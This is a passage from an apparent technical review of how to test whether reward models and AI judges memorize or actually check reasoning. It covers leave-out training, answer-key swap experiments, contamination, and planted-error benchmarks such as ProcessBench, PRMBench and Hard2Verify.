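| How strongly users preferred one answer | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| The user's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
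| Compliance, refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

On PRISM, the probability for pairs in training rose steadily with the gap between the user's two ratings. For pairs left out of training, it hardly changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models waste memory on easy pairs, and should instead use general rules for those and memorize the difficult ones.

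The training method may have caused part of this pattern. On PRISM, the loss included a term based on the gap between the user's ratings, so the pattern was partly built in. On Community, the loss had no such term, and the researchers estimated preference strength from how much users agreed about the same answers. But a reward model can't rank the same two answers both ways, so it was bound to do worse on pairs that users disagreed about, even in training.

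The reward models also memorized incidental details of how the datasets were made. On PRISM, the strongest influence on memorization was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned which language models' answers usually won, and their ranking of the 21 language models was close to the users' ranking. When an answer from a usually preferred model lost, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had been trained on it.

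Relying on a model's style is partly justified, since people did prefer some models' answers. It becomes a mistake when the answers come from a new model or when a weak model happens to be right.

On Community, the reward models did worse on left-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models were not given anyone's education or recruitment date, so they must have responded to some other feature of the group's prompts and preferences.

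The models favoured longer answers and answers that did what the user asked, and these preferences were about twice as strong on pairs left out of training as on pairs in training. The models got the exceptions right mainly by memorizing them, including cases where people had preferred a refusal.

A second analysis of PRISM, which used a sparse autoencoder, supported this. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal representation into a small number of features that people can try to describe. In pairs the models got right with or without training on them, the preferred answers tended to be long, neutral and fully compliant. In pairs they got right only after training on them, the preferred answers were often brief, sometimes a single word. The same analysis found little on Community, where the answers were more alike.

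The estimates for single pairs are rough, because each rests on only five models that had not seen the pair. If the probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{20}+\frac{0.2^2}{5}} = 0.10$$

A difference of 0.40 would stand out from this noise, but one of 0.03 would not. The patterns across thousands of pairs are more reliable.

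To study memorization, the researchers also trained for longer than they needed to. Accuracy on new pairs peaked after one pass through the data, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community, and fell to 63% and 69% after the three passes they used. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorization. But the researchers adjusted only about 2% as many parameters as the full model has, which tends to reduce memorization. A smaller repeat on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely correlated results and slightly more memorization.

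### What this says about answer templates

These results are mostly evidence of the third route, rewarding features that look good on any prompt. They provide little evidence about answer templates, because PRISM has only about two preference pairs per user message and Community has three, which is hardly enough to form a template. An essay scorer, by comparison, may learn from hundreds of answers to one question.

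Leaving out users also differs from leaving out prompts. Most users wrote their own messages, so removing a user usually removed their prompts, but it also removed their tastes and favourite subjects, and a fall in accuracy could come from any of these. Where several Community users had received the same starting prompt, removing one user could still leave that prompt in training through the other users' pairs.

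Most of the conversations had no single correct answer, so the study can't show whether a reward model checks reasoning. It also can't show much about large reward models, which may both memorize more and generalize better.

Counterfactual memorization would miss recall of known results even in a study of mathematics, because the models trained with and without a pair start from the same language model. If that model had already learned that the answer to the rectangle question is 18, both trained models would rank the pair correctly, and the result would look like generalization.

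### How one pair changes the score of another

A template matters because training on some answers changes the scores of others. Zhang and colleagues measured such effects by comparing a model's performance on one example when a different example was included in training and when it was left out. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived mathematically how a single training step changes the scores of other answers, and found that the change depends on how the model calculates its reward.

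An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a small layer on top of a language model. It multiplies the language model's hidden representation of the prompt and answer, a list of numbers $h(x,y)$, by a list of weights $u$:

$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h(x,y)\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. To keep the analysis simple, Razin and colleagues assume that training changes only $u$. One step on a preference pair moves $u$ towards the representation of the chosen answer and away from that of the rejected one. The reward of an unseen answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ then changes by

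$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g = \sigma\big(r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)\big)$. The factor $g$ is 0.5 when the model scores the two answers equally and 0.12 when it already prefers the chosen one by 2, so pairs that it ranks well have less effect.

Suppose the representations have only two entries, (2, 1) for the chosen answer and (0, 1) for the rejected one. Their difference is (2, 0). With a step size of 0.1 and $g = 0.5$, the score of an unseen answer at (1.5, 1) rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15, and the score of one at (−1, 1) falls by 0.10. The answers' wording affects these changes only through their representations. Training on "3 × 6 = 18" can therefore raise the score of "Width times length gives 18" if the language model represents the two similarly.

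An implicit reward model has no extra layer. It uses the language model's own probability of writing the answer, compared with that of a reference model, usually the same model before training:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Developers get such a model when they use direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Here the effect of a training step is a sum over every pairing of a token $a$ in the new answer with a token $b$ in a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient:

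$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - Q(a) - P(b) + \sum_v P(v)\,Q(v)$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for the next token at those points in the new answer and the training answer. Suppose that at both points the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and "no" 0.1. If the chosen training answer contains "yes", the coefficient for "yes" in a new answer is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. For "sure" it is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. So if the contexts are similar, training the model to prefer "yes" can lower the reward for "sure", even though the two mean the same thing here.

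Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts to score agreement above disagreement, with each expressed in a few fixed phrases, such as "A truthful reply is yes" for agreement. Training changed all the parameters, as in their other experiments. On 40 new prompts, both kinds ranked every pair correctly when the answers used the original phrases. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, but the implicit models ranked only 2% correctly.

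An ordinary cross-prompt test would have missed this failure because the answers to the new prompts reused the old wording. A developer should reword the answers as well. Even the explicit models' perfect score shows only that they learned to prefer agreement, which was always the right choice in this experiment.

The researchers then trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as both kinds of reward model. They used 2,000 preference pairs from a chat dataset or 1,000 from a mathematics dataset. The table gives average accuracy.

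| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same test pairs, with answers reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

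The implicit models usually did worse when the wording changed, but those trained on chat did better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain this exception. Rewording and translation also lowered the explicit models' scores by almost 9 points. Bad paraphrases are unlikely to explain much of this drop, because a manual check found that 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning.

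A third kind of reward model, closer to an AI judge, is trained to answer whether a response is correct, and its reward is the probability of "Yes". It behaved much like the explicit models, scoring 66.6% on the reworded and translated chat answers.

Another possible explanation was that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The researchers tested this with a puzzle that asks for a closed loop visiting each point of a network once. Writing a correct loop is much harder than checking one. On new networks, the implicit models chose the right answer 99.3% of the time and the explicit models 98.0%, although the implicit models could not write a single correct loop.

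This is a rare case of small reward models judging new problems by something close to the problems' logic, but they may not have checked every link in an answer. The networks had 10 points and, on average, about 17 of the 45 possible links. If the wrong answers were random orderings of the points, checking only three or four of the ten links in each answer would be enough to score 97% to 99%.

### Cheaper approximations

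Training 25 reward models is affordable for a small model but not for most large ones. *TRAP* (2026), which studies the memorization of private data, shows that training two models in the same way on random halves of the data gives an estimate of counterfactual memorization that is right on average, though noisy for any one example. A developer who splits the data by prompt can reduce the noise by averaging over many prompts, and needs only two training runs.

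Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how much the loss on a chosen set of validation pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(i) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ is how the loss on pair $i$ changes with the model's parameters, $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is how the validation loss changes with them, and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss at the current parameters. A positive result means that training on the pair makes the model worse on the validation set.

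Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly is impractical for a language model. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced it with products of gradients and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. That reduces storage for their 15,000 training pairs from about 2.4 terabytes to under 4 gigabytes. The method was 2.5 times faster than earlier ones, and they trained their 8-billion-parameter reward models on a single graphics card.

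They tested it by switching 6.6% of the labels in a chat dataset to favour longer answers, then using a validation set in which the better answers were short. The method found the altered pairs more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-4o or standard outlier detection methods. Human annotators judged that 47 of 100 pairs it flagged in the original data had the wrong label.

A simpler approximation leaves out $H$ and measures only how similar the gradients are. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that this was better at finding helpful pairs but possibly worse at finding harmful ones. The calculations still took so much computation that the study was limited to one small dataset.

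To look for a template with these methods, a developer could build a validation set in which the template leads to the wrong answer, such as pairs where the rectangle is 4 metres wide and the correct answer is 24, not 18. The developer would then suspect the training pairs with the largest positive influence. But when many pairs share a template, each has only a small influence, as Zhang and colleagues found with templated text, so the developer should add up the influence of all the pairs that share a prompt. Zhang and colleagues also warn that influence functions can be fragile in neural networks. Retraining a few times without the most suspicious prompts would show whether the estimate was right.

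## Changing the answer key to see whether a judge checks or recalls

An AI judge that already knows the answer to a familiar question can grade responses well without reading their reasoning. Leaving preference pairs out of training can't reveal this, but changing the answer key can. Many judges receive a key, a supposedly correct reference answer to compare responses against. If a developer replaces it with a false one, a judge should change its verdicts if it compares responses with the key, but not if it relies on its own knowledge.

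### Four cases with known verdicts

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, built this test from four collections of factual questions. For each question, they paired the original reference answer with a false replacement and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a full answer to match each one. One question asks the judge to complete "Iceland is made up of a series of". The original reference answer is "volcanoes" and the replacement is "glaciers".

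Pairing each of the two keys with each of the two answers gives four cases. The judge's instructions are to grade against the key, so the first row of the table shows the correct verdicts. The other rows show the verdicts a judge would give if it knew the true answer and followed a different rule.

| How the judge decides | Key: volcanoes. Answer: volcanoes | Key: volcanoes. Answer: glaciers | Key: glaciers. Answer: volcanoes | Key: glaciers. Answer: glaciers | Accuracy gap |
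|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the answer with the key | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept | 0 |
| Uses only its own knowledge | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject | 100 |
| Accepts only what fits both the key and its knowledge | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject | 50 |
| Accepts what fits either one | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept | 50 |

The accuracy gap in the last column is the accuracy with original keys minus the accuracy with replaced keys, in percentage points. For $N$ questions,

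$$\text{ACC}^{a} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{b\in\{o,s\}} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{a,b}=y_i^{a,b}\big], \qquad \text{gap} = \text{ACC}^{o}-\text{ACC}^{s}$$

Here $a$ marks whether the key is original ($o$) or swapped ($s$), $b$ marks the same for the answer, $\hat{y}$ is the judge's verdict, and $y$ is the correct verdict.

Lee and colleagues chose replacement answers in several ways. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same collection, so the answer for the number of University of California schools might change from 10 to 126. The table shows results, in percent, for random swaps on SciQ, a collection of science questions. The last two columns split the accuracy with swapped keys into its two cases.

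| Judge | Original key | Swapped key | True answers rejected, as the swapped key requires | Answers matching the swapped key accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 74.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 98.8 |

(For the reasoning version, the two cases average 84.5 rather than 85.2, a small inconsistency in the published figures.)

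GPT-4o's accuracy of 49.8% came from rejecting about 86% of both kinds of answer, not from guessing. This is close to the third rule in the first table. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, which writes out its thoughts before giving a verdict, mostly made the opposite mistake. It accepted a quarter of the true answers even though the key contradicted them. An older model, Qwen-2.5-72B, came nearest to using only its own knowledge, accepting 77% of the true answers and rejecting more than half of those that matched the key. The accuracy gap alone does not show these differences.

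### When knowledge overrides the key

To test whether the gap came from judges misunderstanding the format or instructions, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original key and used the judge's answer as the replacement. The gap almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a replaced key when it matched their own answers.

This control is weaker evidence that the judges put their own beliefs ahead of the key. On these questions the original key contradicts the judge, so a judge that always followed its own answer would do worse with the original key than with the replacement. The judges did about equally well with both. Perhaps they had no firm beliefs about these questions, or the disagreement was trivial. In one example, the two keys for a word meaning the separation of church and state were "separationism" and "secularism".

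The effect of fame is more persuasive. For questions about people, the researchers drew the replacement answers from either the 50 people in one collection with the most Wikipedia views or the 50 with the fewest. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A judge presumably has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to rule out that he played the Elephant Man, but not enough to rule out someone obscure. The gap was also small for facts that change quickly, where a judge's information is likely to be out of date.

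Larger models did not consistently do better. On the random swaps in SciQ, the gap grew from 42 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 to 49 for the 32-billion version and 58 for the 72-billion one, possibly because larger models have learned more science and rely on it. Among the Qwen-3 reasoning models, the gap fell from 40 points at 4 billion parameters to 14 at 30 billion. Lee and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation of current judges, but the 2.3-point gap for GPT-5, released in August 2025, suggests that newer judges may largely have overcome it.

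Telling GPT-4o to use only the key helped a little, reducing its gap on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the gap to 66.2. The researchers read 50 explanations in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had appealed to its own knowledge. For instance, when the key gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the judge wrote that the submitted answer repeated an incorrect name and that the right answer was Shere Khan.

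### Is it wrong to reject a false key?

A teacher who found Bing Russell in an answer key would suspect a misprint and might well mark the answer as GPT-4o did. The experiment's standard instructions did not cover keys that looked wrong, but some developers' instructions do. The grading instructions printed in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) require the judge to treat the supplied answer as authoritative and not to dispute it by attempting the problem.

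Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5 write plausible false keys, such as "glaciers" for Iceland, and kept only those that all thirteen judges considered wrong. The gaps shrank but did not disappear. On SciQ, the gap was 22 points for GPT-4o and 1.3 points for GPT-5. So the absurdity of the original false keys explains some of the rejections, but GPT-4o still rejected about 40% of the answers that matched a plausible key.

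Overriding the key can also be useful, because real keys contain errors. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked GPT-4's reference answers to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Keys can also be incomplete or out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people look up the facts behind answers to trivia and search questions, and estimated that about 30% of the answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong were factually correct. On 26 such answers from an earlier sample, judges that saw only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also saw facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave 0.65 to 0.78.

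In another experiment, Krumdick and colleagues had people edit good reference answers to reach a false result while keeping the original style. Across five judges, agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (which treats all disagreements alike), was 0.69 with the good references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited ones. A reference from a different question did no harm compared with having none, with a kappa of 0.50. When given the subtly false edited references, the judges mostly followed them and marked correct answers wrong. This would count as success in the swapped-reference test, but Krumdick and colleagues counted it as failure because they were measuring whether the verdicts were true. A developer has to choose between these standards before running the test.

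Neither result shows whether a judge can reason. Most questions in the swapped-reference test ask for a fact and require little reasoning. If the test used the question about the 3 by 6 metre rectangle and the key gave 20 as the answer, a judge that remembered 18 and a judge that multiplied the sides would both reject the key. A judge that followed the key could compare the two numbers without understanding area. A small gap is therefore a good sign for a developer with a reliable key, but it doesn't show that the judge could grade accurately without one.

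Conflicts like these are rare when the key is right. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a GPT-5 judge with correct keys graded answers to mathematics exam questions. On the 70,431 answers that a simple program could also grade by matching whole numbers, the judge agreed with the program 99.31% of the time. This is evidence that the judge can match answers to a key, but it provides very little information about how the judge would grade the same answers without one.

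### Grading without a key

Many judges receive no reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues tested how much the grading of such a judge depends on whether it can answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, such as how to account for a telephone lease, and a full reference answer for each. The researchers added 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected reference answers. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or not. The researchers left out the 14% of cases in which the markers reached no clear verdict.

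Five of the six models then served as judges. People had already marked each model's answers, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. The table gives the judges' agreement with the human markers when the judges chose between one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Judge | No reference, question it answered correctly | No reference, question it got wrong | Expert reference, question it answered correctly | Expert reference, question it got wrong |
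|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had got wrong. The judges mainly lacked the right answer, since the expert reference restored most of the agreement on the same pairs. Those questions are presumably also harder, which might make their answers harder for anyone to grade. Letting a judge write its own reference first could lower agreement further. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16, because the reference it wrote usually contained its own wrong answer.

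The comparison doesn't show whether the judges remembered the answers or worked them out, because they could have answered a question correctly either way. It is still evidence that they did little checking of the kind that is easier than solving. Such checking is possible, since in the puzzle that Razin and colleagues used, small reward models recognized correct loops that they could not write. Similarly, a judge that could follow a financial calculation line by line might notice a false step without knowing the final figure. Phi 4 apparently couldn't do this, since it did no better than chance on the questions it had got wrong.

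*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that judges recognize correct answers more reliably on easier problems. Their ability to catch wrong answers has no predictable relationship with difficulty and depends mainly on which model wrote the answer, since stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. A developer who compares questions a judge can and cannot answer should therefore report separately how often the judge rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

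Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that without a reference answer, they tended to give too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a sample that people had also marked, the changed verdicts generally agreed with the human ones.

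*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) helps show how much of this improvement is better judgment. It compares giving a judge a reference answer with giving it the background knowledge needed to assess the answer. On 500 pairs, balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the knowledge and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage came from simple matching, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to notice. When many different answers are acceptable, as with summaries, a reference may also lead a judge to object to correct sentences merely because they differ from it, although the evidence for this was weak.

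Recent judges are still lenient, but how lenient depends on what the developer asks. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings hardly distinguished explanations that identified what the person needed to change from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. When the judges instead rated whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, the AUROC rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. At least two of the judges could therefore check the explanations, but a general question about correctness did not get them to do so.

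### Questions the judge has already seen

A judge that grades best when it knows the answer will look better on a benchmark of well-known questions than it will on new ones. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time when it knows the result and 70% of the time otherwise. If it knows the results for 80% of a benchmark, its score is

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%$$

A developer who then uses it on unsolved research problems should expect something closer to 70%, or less if those problems are also harder.

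Contamination means that benchmark questions appear in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it happens. A web crawl may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its solutions. Developers may also fine-tune a model on similar questions, or include the benchmark deliberately to raise a score. Searching for exact copies misses paraphrases and translations. Estimates of how much of a benchmark is contaminated vary widely. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites audits that flagged as contaminated over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for GPT-3 and over 16% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, for Llama 2.

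Most measurements of contamination's effect test models that answer questions, not judges. One 2024 comparison, summarized in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), found that some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k, an uncontaminated counterpart to GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself. Since judges without a key do worse on questions they can't answer, contamination probably inflates their scores too. The size of the effect may differ, because a judge also sees a proposed solution, which could remind it of a result it would not have produced alone or help it check one it has never seen.

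A developer can measure the effect on a judge directly by writing new questions or changing the numbers in old ones. Changing the numbers requires recalculating the key and the solutions, preferably with a program. Suppose the rectangle is now 4 metres wide and the judge isn't given the key. If it still prefers 18, it is probably recalling the original question. If it prefers 24, it has either followed the working or solved the problem itself and checked only the final answer.

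New numbers can make a solution easier or harder to judge, as well as less familiar. The wider rectangle is an easier test because adding up the four sides gives 20, which no longer matches the area, so a judge that looks only at the result will catch the wrong method. Larger numbers may make judging harder because the arithmetic is harder.

Grading both sets with and without a correct key helps to narrow down the cause of any drop. The results might look like this:

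| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| With a correct key | 96% | 95% |
| Without a key | 90% | 74% |

The judge reads and matches the new answers almost as well as the old ones, so unfamiliar wording or formatting can't explain much of the 16-point drop when it has no key. The judge either recalled the old results or finds the new problems harder to solve. Choosing new questions that people answer correctly about as often as the old ones would help separate these explanations, though questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a language model.

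*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that the altered questions in a modified version of RewardBench may themselves end up in training data once they are public. It suggests hiding the answers or keeping the test questions unpublished. Generating new numbers for each test also helps, but only against a judge that remembers results. A judge that has learned a method for that type of question will pass every time.

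## Planting errors in solutions that look right

The most direct way to test whether a judge can find mistakes in reasoning is to take a correct solution, make one step wrong, and see whether the score falls. Changing the answer key only tests whether the judge follows the key. Small reward models often miss wrong steps in hard mathematics, while strong reasoning models and specially trained proof verifiers do much better.

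### One problem, several edits

The example question is *A shop sells pens at 3 dollars each. How much do 14 pens and a 5 dollar bag cost?* The correct total is 47 dollars. The table gives the original solution and three edited versions, with scores from three imaginary scorers. The first checks the working against the question. The second checks only whether the solution is internally consistent. The third checks nothing and gives lower scores to unfamiliar text.

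| Version | Working | Checks against the question | Checks internal consistency | Dislikes unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 × 14 = 42, and 42 + 5 = 47 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Slip | 3 × 14 = 44, and 44 + 5 = 49 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Misreading | 3 × 16 = 48, and 48 + 5 = 53 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Harmless rewording | Fourteen pens cost 42 dollars, and the bag brings the total to 47 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

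The second scorer catches the arithmetic error, because 3 × 14 is not 44 whatever the question is, but it misses the misreading, because the solution would be correct if the question were about 16 pens.

The rewording is there as a control. Without it, the third scorer would seem to have caught both mistakes, since its score fell by 0.25 each time. To remove the effect of editing, a developer can subtract the fall caused by the harmless edit from the fall caused by the error:

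$$\big(S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{flawed}}\big)-\big(S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{reworded}}\big)=S_{\text{reworded}}-S_{\text{flawed}}$$

For the slip, this gives the first scorer 0.85 and the third 0. The original score cancels out, so the useful comparison is between the flawed version and the reworded one. The same person or model should make both edits and change about the same amount of text.

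A scorer that has memorized the total could still reject 49 and 53 without checking the steps. To rule this out, a developer can plant two errors that cancel, so that both steps are wrong but the final answer is right, as in "3 × 14 = 44, and 44 + 5 = 47". Removing half the steps, as Xu and colleagues did, is a weaker test because it takes away information without making anything false.

With a process reward model, the result also depends on how the developer combines the step scores. If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the minimum is 0.2, the average is 0.67 and the last score is 0.9. A developer who looks only at the last score would conclude that the model missed the error, even though it gave the faulty second step 0.2.

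### Harmless edits in practice

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested how harmless and harmful edits to solutions changed the scores given by two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen. Rewording a solution or changing its wordiness moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. Attaching an unrelated question typically lowered Skywork's score by about 0.8 but hardly changed Qwen's. Planting false assumptions in the steps often lowered Qwen's score by a full point, but for many solutions the score did not change.

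Qwen's model therefore behaved much like the second scorer in the pens example. It detected some mistakes within a solution but did not detect that the solution belonged to another question, so it would probably miss a change from 14 pens to 16.

Changes to a solution's structure can have larger effects. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) added steps that only restated earlier ones, which raised the scores Qwen's model gave by more than a tenth in 48% of solutions. This need not contradict the small changes in the other study, since a rise from 0.20 to 0.23 is more than a tenth of the original score but only 0.03 in absolute terms. Reordering steps also reduced the correlation between correctness and the scores from another model, Math-Shepherd, from 0.38 to about 0.23.

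Some of these supposedly harmless edits made solutions invalid. Three annotators reviewed a sample and judged 11% of the reordered solutions invalid, compared with 1% of those with added confident phrases. The researchers removed the invalid ones. They also checked 200 solutions with planted errors and found that 98% kept the style of the original. A change in style could have let a scorer spot the errors without following the mathematics.

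### ProcessBench and PRMBench

Benchmarks apply the same idea to thousands of solutions, with either natural or planted errors. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench* from 3,400 solutions that twelve open language models had written to problems from school to Olympiad level. Any errors were the models' own. Up to five annotators with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the solution as sound. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three annotators agreed.

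ProcessBench requires finding only the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. In the misread pens solution, for example, 48 + 5 = 53 is correct arithmetic based on a wrong number.

Its score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer names the right step, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it passes:

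$$F = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}}+a_{\text{sound}}}$$

A scorer that judges 40% of flawed solutions and 95% of sound ones correctly has a harmonic mean of 2 × 0.40 × 0.95 / 1.35, or about 56%, compared with an ordinary average of 67.5%. A scorer that passes every solution has a harmonic mean of 0% and an ordinary average of 50%.

Some real cases are close to this example. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) lists a reward model that passed 99.0% of sound solutions to school-level problems but found the first error in only 33.8% of flawed ones, for a score of 50.4%. A reader who saw only that score could mistake this very lenient model for one that was right half the time on both kinds of solution.

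For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o plant specified types of error in correct solutions, such as contradicting an earlier step, dropping a necessary condition or stating something false with great confidence. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable, so a small share of the labels is probably wrong.

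PRMBench combines accuracy on sound and wrong steps into one score, where random guessing gets 50. The best models in the original study, o1-mini and an early Gemini reasoning model, both scored 68.8, while people scored 83.8. Many reward models were too lenient. ReasonEval-7B, for instance, correctly judged 95.5% of sound steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones.

PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors, so part of it doesn't measure correctness. Shihab and colleagues used almost the same kind of edit as a harmless control. Before treating a result on either test as a fault, a developer should decide whether repetition ought to lower a score. They should also report the redundancy category separately.

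Song and colleagues also used seven reward models to choose among eight solutions to each problem, and found almost no relationship between how often a model chose a right answer and its PRMBench score. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven, 47.0, but it chose right answers more often than Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 65.5. This is weak evidence that choosing answers and finding wrong steps are unrelated skills, because there were only seven models and their results at choosing answers differed by less than 3 points. It does show that a reward model can be useful for picking right final answers while being poor at finding wrong steps.

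### Harder proofs and stronger judges

By late 2025, these benchmarks were too easy to show how well scorers could check the best models' work. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems. Most of the problems had no short final answer for a scorer to recall. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. They marked a step wrong even if its only fault was that it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification.

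The table gives harmonic means, calculated as in ProcessBench, for labelling every step and for naming the first wrong one.

| Scorer | Labelling every step | Naming the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 34.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

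The Qwen reward model had scored 78.3 at naming the first wrong step on ProcessBench, and Llama had scored 58.0. The weaker judges failed in the same way as before, by marking nearly every step as correct. Pandit and colleagues also give ordinary averages, and the two accuracies follow from these. If $A$ is the ordinary average and $H$ the harmonic mean, the accuracies are

$$A \pm \sqrt{A(A-H)}$$

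For Llama, which averages 54.3, this gives 98% on sound steps and 10% on wrong ones. For GPT-5, which averages 86.5, it gives 94% on one kind of step and 79% on the other.

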